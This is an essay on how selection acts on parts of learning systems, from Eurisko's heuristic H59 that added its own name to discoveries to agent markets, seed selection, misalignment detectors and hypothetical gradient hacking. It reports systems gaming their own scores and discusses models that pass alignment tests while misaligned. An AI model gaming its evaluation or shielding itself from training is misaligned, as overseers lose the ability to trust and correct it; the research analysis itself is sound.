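The best-known case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb). *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that every concept had a Worth, a number up to 1,000, and a slot that named its creator. Eurisko designed fleets for a war game and changed the Worths as it learned from simulated battles. Energy guns started at 500 and dropped to 100, because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. The resulting fleet won a national tournament in 1981.

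Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so it could rate, modify and delete them too. Lenat (1983), in *Nature of Heuristics III*, reports that one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon had a Worth close to the maximum. Lenat's team couldn't see what was so good about H59 until they watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

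Eurisko could remove useless heuristics. It once loosened the conditions of a successful rule, H12, by replacing an "and" with an "or". The new version was flagged as relevant much more often but never turned out to be relevant in more cases, and Eurisko deleted it. The difference from H59 is that the loosened rule did not change the records of its own usefulness.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

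H59 is closer to the strong claim than anything in the circuit experiments. It arose while the system was running, and it did well by raising its own score. Johnson says it performed no useful function. But it was only one rule, and Lenat doesn't report that it made Eurisko's discoveries worse.

*Demons in Imperfect Search*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, argues that a flawed search can give rise to a second selection process with different aims. In the comments, a reader offered H59 as an example and then had doubts. The reader argued that Eurisko, if left running, would probably have stayed stuck with a rule that inserted its own name, and would never have produced anything cleverer. A second selection process would need many self-crediting rules competing with each other, with the more effective ones replacing the less effective.

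Eurisko met some of the conditions for that. One of its heuristics recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded, so H59 could in principle have had modified descendants. But Lenat describes no descendants, and his protected layer ended the experiment, so the dead-end reading fits the record better.

Another strange heuristic from Eurisko shows that a rule's origin has little to do with its survival. Eurisko generated a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that it should eliminate them. That rule happened to be among the first it deleted.

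### Rules that pay each other

H59 credited itself with conjectures it had not helped produce. Even without such a rule, giving credit to the right parts is difficult because a success often depends on much earlier steps. In the 1980s, John Holland proposed a solution for his classifier systems, collections of simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, post this message". Each rule has a strength, and rules bid for the right to act.

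In Holland's bucket brigade, when a rule acts, the program subtracts the rule's bid from its strength and adds the same amount to the strength of the rule that acted before it. The rule that reaches the goal receives the reward.

Suppose rules A, B and C must act in that order to earn a reward of 10. Each starts with a strength of 4 and bids half of it. A has no predecessor, so its payment leaves the system.

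| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After run 1 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| After run 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| After run 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| After run 4 | 9 | 15 | 19 |
| After run 5 | 12 | 17 | 19.5 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 20 |

C gains first, because only C receives the reward. In the second run C bids more, so B gains, and in the third run B bids more, so A gains. In the end every rule gives up 10 and receives 10. A has become as strong as C although it never receives the reward directly, and no central judge had to work out that A's step mattered.

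The weakness of Holland's version is that many rules can be active at once. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that the active rules usually share the reward, so a rule can earn reward just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm.

We can add a rule D to the example. It is active at the last step whatever B has done, its payments leave the system, and it splits the reward with C. D also interferes with C's action, so the chain succeeds only 80% of the time. The system's average reward falls from 10 to 8, of which C and D get 4 each. Both settle at an average strength of 8, even though D only makes C's action less likely to succeed. C can now pay B only 4, so B and A drop to 8 as well. All four rules now have the same average strength, so their strengths don't show that D is the one to remove.

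### Property rights in Hayek

Eric Baum built Hayek, a system named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to remove this opportunity. Each agent is a small computer program with a sum of money. At every step, Hayek auctions the whole problem to one agent. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward as well as the next winner's bid. An owner can keep the problem at no cost by outbidding everyone else, because it then pays itself.

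Under these rules, D would have to buy the problem before it could earn anything. D's interference makes the last step worth 8 on average, so D would eventually run out of money if it regularly bid more than 8, while C can afford to bid up to 10.

Agents in Hayek can't create money. What one agent pays, another receives, and an agent that grows rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself and supplies the copy's starting funds. Agents that trade badly lose their money to others, and Hayek deletes any agent whose money falls below its initial capital. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the whole system gets from the world. Their argument is about the long run, and a harmful agent can do damage before it is deleted.

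One test of Hayek was a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using only three working stacks and moving one block at a time. It learned to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high. The other learning methods tested solved puzzles with stacks of eight blocks at most, and only with a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct.

The experiments that broke the system's own rules are more relevant here. When agents could create money, the system learned to exploit that instead of solving hard puzzles. When money leaked out too fast, the population collapsed into more or less random agents. In another set of runs, each bidder's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, whereas before the highest bidder always won. Researchers had recommended this change in the literature on classifier systems. Everything else stayed the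 same, but these runs never got past six blocks, even with the counting function.

Property rights also have a drawback. An agent goes broke unless the agents that act after it bid more, on average, than it paid. Many programs that a person could write in the rule language of an early version of Hayek would therefore break down as their agents went broke, even though the programs would solve the problem. That version could handle large puzzles only if it received rewards for partial progress, and *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) still relied on such rewards. These rewards bring back some of the risk, because a designer has to decide what counts as progress, and an agent can earn the reward without helping to finish the puzzle.

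### Parts that must work with any partner

Another way to score a part is to try it in many teams. In cooperative coevolution, each role in a team has its own population of candidates. The program scores a candidate by its results with partners drawn at random from the other populations. Using many teams makes it less likely that a poor candidate scores well only because its partners were strong.

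Averaging over partners has a side effect. Suppose a team has two roles. The first role has two candidates, a specialist and a safe candidate, and the second has three kinds of partner in equal numbers.

| | With partner X | With partner Y | With partner Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Safe candidate | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best team is the specialist with partner X, but the safe candidate has the higher average and takes over. X then scores 6, the same as Y and Z, so selection no longer favours X, and the best team becomes harder to find. The specialist would win only if X made up more than five-ninths of the partners.

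No part in this example gains by harming its team. The score measures average performance across the present population of partners, and the safe candidate does well on that measure. Recombination similarly favors genes that perform well on average across the genes they are combined with.

Scoring each candidate by its best result would favour the specialist. With ten random partners, the specialist would miss X only about 2% of the time. But a best result can also be lucky, and luck matters more in most tasks than in a fixed table.

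### When a team score did worse

Selecting whole cages solved these problems for Muir's hens, but *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (Rollins and Schrum, 2017) reports a case in which scoring each part by its team's success made things worse. Rollins and Schrum evolved three simulated predators that had to catch two prey on a grid whose opposite edges join, so the prey couldn't be cornered. The prey always fled the nearest predator. If the predators simply chased them, predators and prey went round in circles, so a successful team needed at least one predator to wait in the prey's path.

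Rollins and Schrum drew each of a team's three predators from its own population, and each predator played in ten random teams. They compared three scores. The individual score counted a predator's own catches and its own final distance from each prey. The team score counted the team's catches and the average distance of all three predators. The third score combined the two. They ran each version 30 times, for 300 generations per run.

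With ordinary neural networks, predators selected on the individual score caught far more prey than those selected on the team score. Combining the scores gave almost the same result as using the individual score alone.

Rollins and Schrum suspect that the distance part of the team score explains the result. A predator that waited far from the prey increased the average distance, which lowered the score of every teammate, so selection pushed all three to chase. Under the individual score, a predator that chased lost nothing when a teammate stayed back. If they are right, the experiment is better evidence about a badly chosen team score than about selecting teams. They didn't test a different distance measure, so the explanation remains a guess.

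The gap closed when each network had two output modules and could switch between them. One module typically handled chasing and the other blocking and herding, and nearly every team then caught nearly all the prey, whichever score was used for selection. Rollins and Schrum think that a behaviour with little early benefit could survive in the less used module until it became valuable. A rarely used module could presumably protect a harmful behaviour from selection in the same way.

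### Selfish policies with a shared reward

One part of an agent can be selected on an individual score and another on a group score. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) divided each agent into a policy network, which chose actions, and a small reward network, which determined what the policy learned to seek, and selected the two on different scores.

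The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, they earned points by collecting apples, but apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only where others remained nearby, so a group that picked everything quickly ended up with less. During play, agent i learned from a combined reward

rᵢ = own points + uᵢ

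where uᵢ came from the reward network and depended on how many points each player had recently received. A reward network could, for example, make an agent treat other players' apples as partly its own.

In the main experiment, all five players in an episode used the same reward network, each with a different policy. Selection copied policies according to the points that each player earned for itself, and copied reward networks according to the group's total. The researchers compared this with several alternatives:

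| Reward network | How players were grouped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Near zero in Cleanup, about 400 points in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on its own points | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | Same as no reward network at random |
| One per agent, selected on its own points | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high in both |
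| Shared, selected on the group's points | At random | About as high |

The clearest warning is in the second row, where agents had a reward network that could have made them care about others. When the networks were selected by each agent's own points, they evolved to be selfish and did little good.

The last two rows fit the biologists' accounts of cooperation, one through sorting and the other through group selection. To sort the players, the program had to measure how cooperative each one was, for example by timing how long it had spent cleaning. Few real settings offer a reliable measure of that kind, but the shared reward network didn't need one.

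Selection among policies still favoured any policy that collected apples while others cleaned. But the policies also learned during play, from a reward that had been selected on group results. Wang and colleagues kept changing which policies a reward network worked with, so a network couldn't succeed by suiting only a few of them. The result is limited by the assumption that every agent had perfect information about the others' points, and the researchers list noise and deception among the things still to test.

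### Experts that compete for inputs

Mixture-of-experts models have clearly separate parts and a mechanism that chooses among them, but these features alone don't create such conflicts. Gradient descent trains the experts on the shared loss, and they compete only for inputs. An expert has no wealth or fitness that it could raise by making the model's answers worse.

A small network called the router scores every expert for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In top-k gating, only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer's output is

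y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from input x, and gᵢ is a weight based on its score. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight w inside expert i is

∂L/∂w = gᵢ · ∂L/∂y · ∂Eᵢ/∂w

The middle factor is the effect of the layer's output on the whole model's loss, and it is the same for every chosen expert. For an expert that the router didn't choose, gᵢ is zero, so that expert gets no gradient from the token.

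This creates a feedback loop. Suppose two experts have errors of 0.99 and 1.00 on some kind of text, each example an expert processes cuts its error by 1%, and the router always picks the expert with the smaller error. After 100 examples, the first expert's error is 0.36 and the second's is still 1.00, because a lead of 0.01 was enough for the first expert to get every example. Unlike the slower of the two pathways that shared an error, an expert that the router doesn't pick stops learning immediately, even if the error is still large.

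Without a remedy, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens while the rest of the model goes to waste. A common remedy is to add a balancing loss to the training loss:

balancing loss = αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of choices that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and an even split, N Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1. If one expert has 70% of both f and P and the others have 10% each, the value rises to 2.08. Gradient descent then lowers the router's preference for the popular expert.

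The balancing loss competes with the prediction loss, since it can lead the router to send a token to an expert that handles it less well. A newer method, loss-free balancing, replaces the balancing loss with an adjustable bonus, which is added to each expert's score only when the router chooses experts. After each training step, a fixed rule slightly lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. If two experts score 0.60 and 0.50 and have bonuses of −0.06 and +0.06, the second ranks higher, at 0.56 to 0.54, but its weight in the output still depends on its original score of 0.50.

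Either method weakens the link between an expert's usefulness and how much training it gets. An expert that contributes little still receives tokens to maintain balance, which keeps other experts from crowding it out. The shared loss still determines what it learns from those tokens.

An even load doesn't show that experts have specialised. A router that assigned tokens at random would also balance the load, but nothing would lead the experts to differ. Specialisation also depends on the batch over which developers enforce the balance. If the batch is small and contains only computer code, balancing the load spreads the code across all the experts. If the batch is large and varied, one expert can process most of the code and another most of the French while the load stays even.

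### Markets of language-model agents

Some systems built from language models again score each part separately. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues revived the Hayek design with agents that share one language model and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions given to the model. One part of each prompt covers when the agent should act, and another covers how. The model's weights never change, so selection acts only on the prompts.

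Each agent has a fixed bid and some wealth. When agents bid to act, the highest bidder pays the previous actor, as in the bucket brigade, and collects any reward. Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and the system removes those whose wealth is below zero. Rich agents produce slightly changed copies of their prompts, and bankrupt agents produce corrected ones. The first time a newcomer bids, the system sets its bid just above its rivals' bids, which guarantees it at least one trial.

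Populations of agents restricted to short outputs and narrow roles initially solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems. After training, the average run reached 43.9% and the best reached 57.0%. The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, has an officially reported score of 51.9% without those restrictions. The market therefore made the restricted agents much better, but usually not better than one unrestricted agent.

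A test on questions about company finances is more favourable, because there the average run also beat the single agent. Qi and colleagues removed one component of the system at a time:

| System | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
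| Without corrected versions of bankrupt agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Most of the benefit came from revising and copying prompts. Removing the auctions lowered performance by 4.5 percentage points on average, while removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered it by 26.5. This is some evidence that selection among prompts works, and weaker evidence that it works because of the prices.

Qi and colleagues also checked whether one agent with access to every tool would take over the market. It multiplied briefly, around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, and then shrank back to a single copy. Two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers attribute this to specialists developing more precise instructions while the generalist's prompt filled up with broad advice.

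All these figures measure the accuracy of the whole population, which can rise even if some agents earn money without contributing. Fixed bids allow this. Suppose one agent solves a problem, and a second then restates the answer and collects a reward of 10. If the second agent's bid is 6, it keeps 4 each time for adding nothing. The first agent can't outbid it to keep the problem, as it could in Hayek, so the second agent's profit shrinks only if newcomers with higher bids start doing the same thing. An evaluator could look for such an agent by removing agents one at a time and checking whether accuracy falls as much as expected from each agent's wealth.

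## Selection among checkpoints, training runs and model populations

Developers literally copy whole models, just as a market of prompts copies its richest agents. They save checkpoints, repeat training runs, keep the version that scores best and build the next one from it. Here the part is a complete model, and the whole is the development process. Developers usually select models by testing their outputs, so a trait that the test can't detect spreads only by chance or because it accompanies a trait that the test can detect.

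### Ways of choosing a model

Early stopping is the simplest form of this selection. Developers test checkpoints on examples held back from training and keep one from before the score starts to fall. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are much alike, so a hundred of them vary less than models from a hundred separate runs. Stopping early also gives the model less time to learn to exploit mistakes in the training objective. A post co-written by Westover and Khandelwal for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that researchers limit the number of reinforcement-learning steps for this reason. With more steps, the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, the network that scores its answers.

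Developers can also repeat a run with different seeds and keep the best result. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Population-based training makes such choices repeatedly while the models are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a cycle that one version runs as follows:

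1. Each model trains by gradient descent for a while, with its own settings for things like the step size.
2. In the exploit step, a model in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random model from the top 20%.
3. In the explore step, the copy multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and then training resumes.

On a set of 3D navigation and memory games, the best of 40 agents trained this way averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 agents that had random settings and never copied each other. In each of the two experiments for which the researchers drew family trees, every final agent descended from a single initial one. Each copy has one parent, so the number of original lines can fall but never rise. A copy also takes all of its parent's weights, including any that contribute nothing to the score or do harm that the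 score doesn't measure.

The score used to select models can differ from the loss used to train them. In a translation experiment, gradient descent trained each model in the usual way, while the exploit step selected models by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Selection between models therefore added a second objective, which ordinary training of a single network lacks.

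Population-based training can also end up with worse networks because it greedily copies the current leader, according to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). A smaller step size tends to bring a quick improvement, so models that reduce it early can displace models that would have done better later. According to the paper, good hand-tuned schedules often keep the step size large for much of training.

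Evolutionary merging starts from finished models. In its simplest form, it mixes the weights of several models that share an architecture:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

A search program varies the proportions λ, tests each mixture and makes new variations of the best ones. The resulting model has several parents, as in sexual reproduction, but the search selects proportions of whole models, so it can't select a single circuit.

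### How much one choice can achieve

Choosing one candidate out of n supplies at most log₂ n bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the candidates' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score also rises slowly with n:

| Number of candidates | Most bits a choice can supply | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
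| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Because of the limit on bits, choosing one of n candidates can make a trait at most n times as common among winners as among candidates. If one candidate in a million has an elaborate way of passing a test, the best of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of having it. A single choice therefore only sorts what training has already produced, like selection among the peppered moths. Gradient descent is much more powerful because it gets a direction for every weight at every step.

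The effects of repeated selection accumulate if new variation appears between rounds. Ten rounds of choosing the best of 100 can supply up to 66 bits, enough in principle to single out something far too rare to appear in any one round. This can happen in population-based training and in a long series of models, each built from the last.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A model's test score is partly quality and partly luck with the particular questions. Choosing the highest score favours both, but the luck doesn't carry over to new questions. If quality and luck both follow bell curves, and real differences in quality account for a fraction r of the variance in scores, then

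expected real advantage of the winner = r × its advantage in score

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how small r can be. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some networks exceeded 95%. He split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

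The networks' errors on different images were close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If the two successes were independent, 22.0% would recognise both. The actual figure was 21.8%.

Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, and Jordan estimated that real differences between the runs made up about a twentieth of the variance. By the formula, the highest-scoring of 100 runs would then be about 0.37 points above average, but only 0.02 points of that would reflect a real difference.

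Testing the winner on fresh data removes the exaggeration in its score. In the translation experiment, population-based training raised BLEU by 0.52 on the sentences used for selection and by 0.35 on a separate test set. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of sentences may differ in difficulty. In an experiment with image generators, Jaderberg and colleagues selected with one scoring network and reported results from another. The gains were 0.41 and 0.44, so the improvement from selection was real.

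Jordan's result also has limits. When he trained networks only briefly, those that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other. He also found real differences between seeds when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

### The same score with different behaviour

The best-known demonstration of such differences used BERT, the language model in which Bhaskar and colleagues later searched for competing subnetworks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on the same sentence-pair task 100 separate times, each from the same pretrained copy. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

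All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But when the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scored zero was consistently applying a wrong rule, such as the shared-word shortcut.

Competition between circuits could contribute to such differences, though the experiment did not test for it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the models that relied on the shortcut and those that handled these sentences better lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

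D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may still behave differently elsewhere.

When a problem is underspecified, the data don't determine which rule a model learns, so one seed may give a good rule and another a bad one. Some failures on new data have a different cause. If doctors have drawn ink around suspicious moles, the ink predicts the diagnosis, and any model that fits the data well should learn to use it, so training again with another seed wouldn't help.

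D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds, and 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from one pretrained checkpoint. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
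| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On ordinary photographs, the differences between runs were no larger than random errors would produce, which agrees with Jordan. On objects in unusual settings, the differences were larger, so some runs really were better than others. The bigger model was more accurate on every test, but its runs still differed.

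A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs had no reliable relation to its accuracy on the altered ones. Choosing the best of the 50 runs by the standard score would therefore have left performance on pixelated images almost entirely to chance. Selecting a run that handled pixelated images well would have required a test that included them.

### Differences between runs of newer language models

More recent work also finds that averages are steady while details vary. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language model pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent between seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training.

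Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between pairs of models was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If models used four possible answers equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two of them agreed on 62.5% of questions. These small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from different guesses.

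Larger models may differ less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones.

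Runs with similar average scores can still differ in a particular skill. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% across a range of tasks, but their grammar scores differed by up to 1.6 points. An extra training stage appeared to lower the grammar score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another.

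Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, also adds variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on one language task had a variance of 18.2 across five random seeds (a standard deviation of 4.3 points), and that no seed was best on every task.

Safety scores also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models fine-tuned with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the original, regardless of seed.

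Picking the safest of several runs also depends on how developers measure safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems made it less harmful according to one benchmark and more harmful according to another. Two developers who each used a different one of these benchmarks could disagree about whether to keep the fine-tuned model.

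All this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, which are too expensive to pretrain repeatedly for a comparison. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies of how models refuse harmful requests had compared models of different sizes or families, but never models from separate training runs of the same recipe.

### Choosing with a test and training against it

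Developers who have a test for misalignment can either train first and discard models that fail it, or include the test in the loss so that training pushes models to pass. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that discarding models can work even where training on the test would fail.

Suppose 10% of candidates are bad, and 20% of bad models and 90% of good ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 bad models and 810 good ones pass, so 2.4% of the passing models are bad. If training against the test makes bad models pass 90% of the time without making them good, 90 bad models and 810 good ones pass. The share of bad models among those that pass is then 10%, the same as before the test.

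In MacDermott's harsher example, 90% of candidates are misaligned, and the test correctly classifies 90% of models of either kind. Discarding failures raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. He expects training against the test to leave the share at about 10%, because he assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in weight space that is still misaligned but passes. Gradient descent can then make a small change that fixes the test result and little else. He accepts that this prediction is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from probability alone.

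The calculation for discarding assumes each new candidate is an independent draw. Developers usually look for the highest score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so their choices partly resemble training. MacDermott still thinks trying things until one scores well applies much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Population-based training with a misalignment test as its score would be a harder case, because the models that passed would supply the weights for the next round.

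A reader objected that candidates from one developer are likely to succeed or fail together. This can remove the whole benefit of testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's candidates are bad and a 90% chance that they are all good. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, the released model is bad 10% of the time. When the candidates are all bad, the test only delays the release, by an average of four failed attempts.

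In this situation the failures are the useful evidence. With the same pass rates, one failure raises the probability that all the candidates are bad from 10% to 47%, and a second raises it to 88%. A developer who treats each failure as bad luck and tries again ignores most of the information the test can provide.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes a similar point about shared causes and recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training methods to abandon. It also argues that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. The odds that a passing model is good are

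odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Training on the test may lower the last ratio, but it may also improve the odds before testing. In the first example, if training cut the share of bad candidates from 10% to 2%, only 2% of released models would be bad even if the test could no longer tell bad models from good ones, which is slightly better than 2.4%. The reply suggests that this is most plausible early in training, before a model is capable enough to fake a good result. The outcome depends on the test and the training method, and neither post includes an experiment.

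### A simulated population of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when developers select models with an imperfect test over many generations. Each simulated model consists of a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test) and a value (how good its effects actually are), and the correlation between the two is ρ. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative, so the word doesn't imply intention.

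A model's fitness F is its average signal on the test questions that activate its beliefs. The chance that model i becomes a parent of a model in the next generation is

pᵢ = exp(βFᵢ) / Σ exp(βFⱼ)

where β sets the strength of selection. At a β of 15, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher than another's is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen.

Eicher built the simulation in five levels. The first two use exact copying and draw beliefs from a single bell-shaped distribution. The third draws beliefs from three clusters, the fourth adds mutation and questions that activate similar beliefs together, and the fifth lets the test change.

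At the start, the expected share of deceptive beliefs in the single distribution is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This share is 25% with no correlation. By the end of the simplest simulation, it had risen to an average of 34.7% across 50 runs. It was zero with perfect correlation.

This rise is less alarming than it looks, because harmful beliefs needn't have become more common for it to happen. The average true value stayed close to zero, as expected when the test carries no information about value. Selection replaced beliefs that looked bad with beliefs that looked good, and about half of each kind were harmful. If the share of beliefs with a positive signal rose from 50% to 69%, the share of deceptive beliefs, which are harmful but have a positive signal, would rise from 25% to about 35%.

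With three clusters, the deceptive share ended at 31.8% even when only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster. The share also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that happen to have a positive signal and a negative value, so the two percentages measure different things.

Mutation matters more, because it lets selection keep finding beliefs that look better. At a β of 15, mutation raised average fitness from 0.70 to 0.96, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer watching only the test scores. But the average true value remained slightly below zero and was a little lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

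Eicher also compared ways of improving the test. Raising the correlation over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered fitness. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, reduced true value. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while fitness stayed about the same. The paper concludes that fitness improved too, but its results don't support this. Eicher didn't test these changes in pairs, so the experiment can't show whether all three were necessary.

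The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about tests and inheritance, several of which are unlike real development. Beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and mutation draws new beliefs at random, whereas gradient descent changes a model in a chosen direction. Eicher compares copying to fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint, and β to how strongly benchmarks influence which models people use. He doesn't estimate β or ρ from any laboratory's records, so the percentages are not forecasts of how many deceptive models real developers would select.

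## Whether patterns inside a network could protect themselves from training

A harmful trait can spread through a series of models because developers copy whole checkpoints. Nothing copies the circuits inside a single network, so a circuit could protect itself only by affecting how training changes its weights. Gradient hacking is the hypothetical case of a model, or a part of one, doing this. If it occurred, it would strongly support the claim that parts acquire self-protecting traits, but the arguments about it are almost entirely theoretical.

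### Demons in a landscape

A common picture of training is a ball rolling downhill, where its position represents the network's weights and its height represents the loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it from a steep drop on the other side. *Demons in Imperfect Search* describes a ball that keeps passing bumps that push it in different directions. It can follow only one of them, and the bumps that steer it most strongly determine which bumps it meets next. If this continues long enough, the ball may end up confined by high walls, where it almost stops descending. The essay calls such a self-perpetuating pattern a demon.

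One of the essay's examples is the origin of life. Chemical reactions tend to lower a system's free energy, roughly the energy available to do work, but barriers block many of the reactions that would do so. Some early molecules happened to raise or lower barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. Molecules that did this better became more common. This eventually led to living cells, which store energy that simpler chemistry would have released.

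In replies to readers, the essay's author distinguished demons from ordinary pits, which can also trap the ball. A demon needs a second selection process, in which patterns that steer the ball well regularly displace patterns that steer it badly. No such selection occurs when a ball stops in the first large pit it reaches. The landscape also needs some regularity, so that a pattern that steers the ball in one place tends to keep steering it further on. The author didn't expect demons on a surface of unrelated random bumps, but couldn't say which measurable properties of a landscape would produce them.

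One reader doubted that the physical examples apply to computing. An organism maintains itself with energy from its surroundings, whereas a pattern in a loss landscape takes only time from the training program. Engineers can also go back to an earlier checkpoint or restart training.

### A simulated landscape with walls

Another reader built a landscape to see whether gradient descent could produce a demon. Its loss is

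L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · Sⱼ(x)

where the sum covers 16 side dimensions. The first term is a steady slope, so the loss falls by 1 for each unit of x₀. Each Sⱼ is a pattern of hills, made by adding five random waves, that repeats every 2π in every direction. The constant ε is 0.0025, which makes the hills low at first. But the formula multiplies each pattern by its own coordinate, so moving away from zero along x₇ makes pattern 7 stronger.

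This allows a feedback loop. If the ridges in pattern 7 deflect some of the downhill motion towards larger values of x₇, the ridges grow and deflect more of it. A pattern whose steepest slope along x₀ is 4 could cancel the steady slope once x₇ reached 100, because 0.0025 × 100 × 4 = 1.

The reader ran the search for 5,000 steps, starting with every coordinate at zero. Each step combined a fixed-length move down the gradient with a random move of about the same length. For the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily and the side coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to strengthen itself, and some side coordinates grew rapidly. Progress slowed after about 3,500 steps. From step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley.

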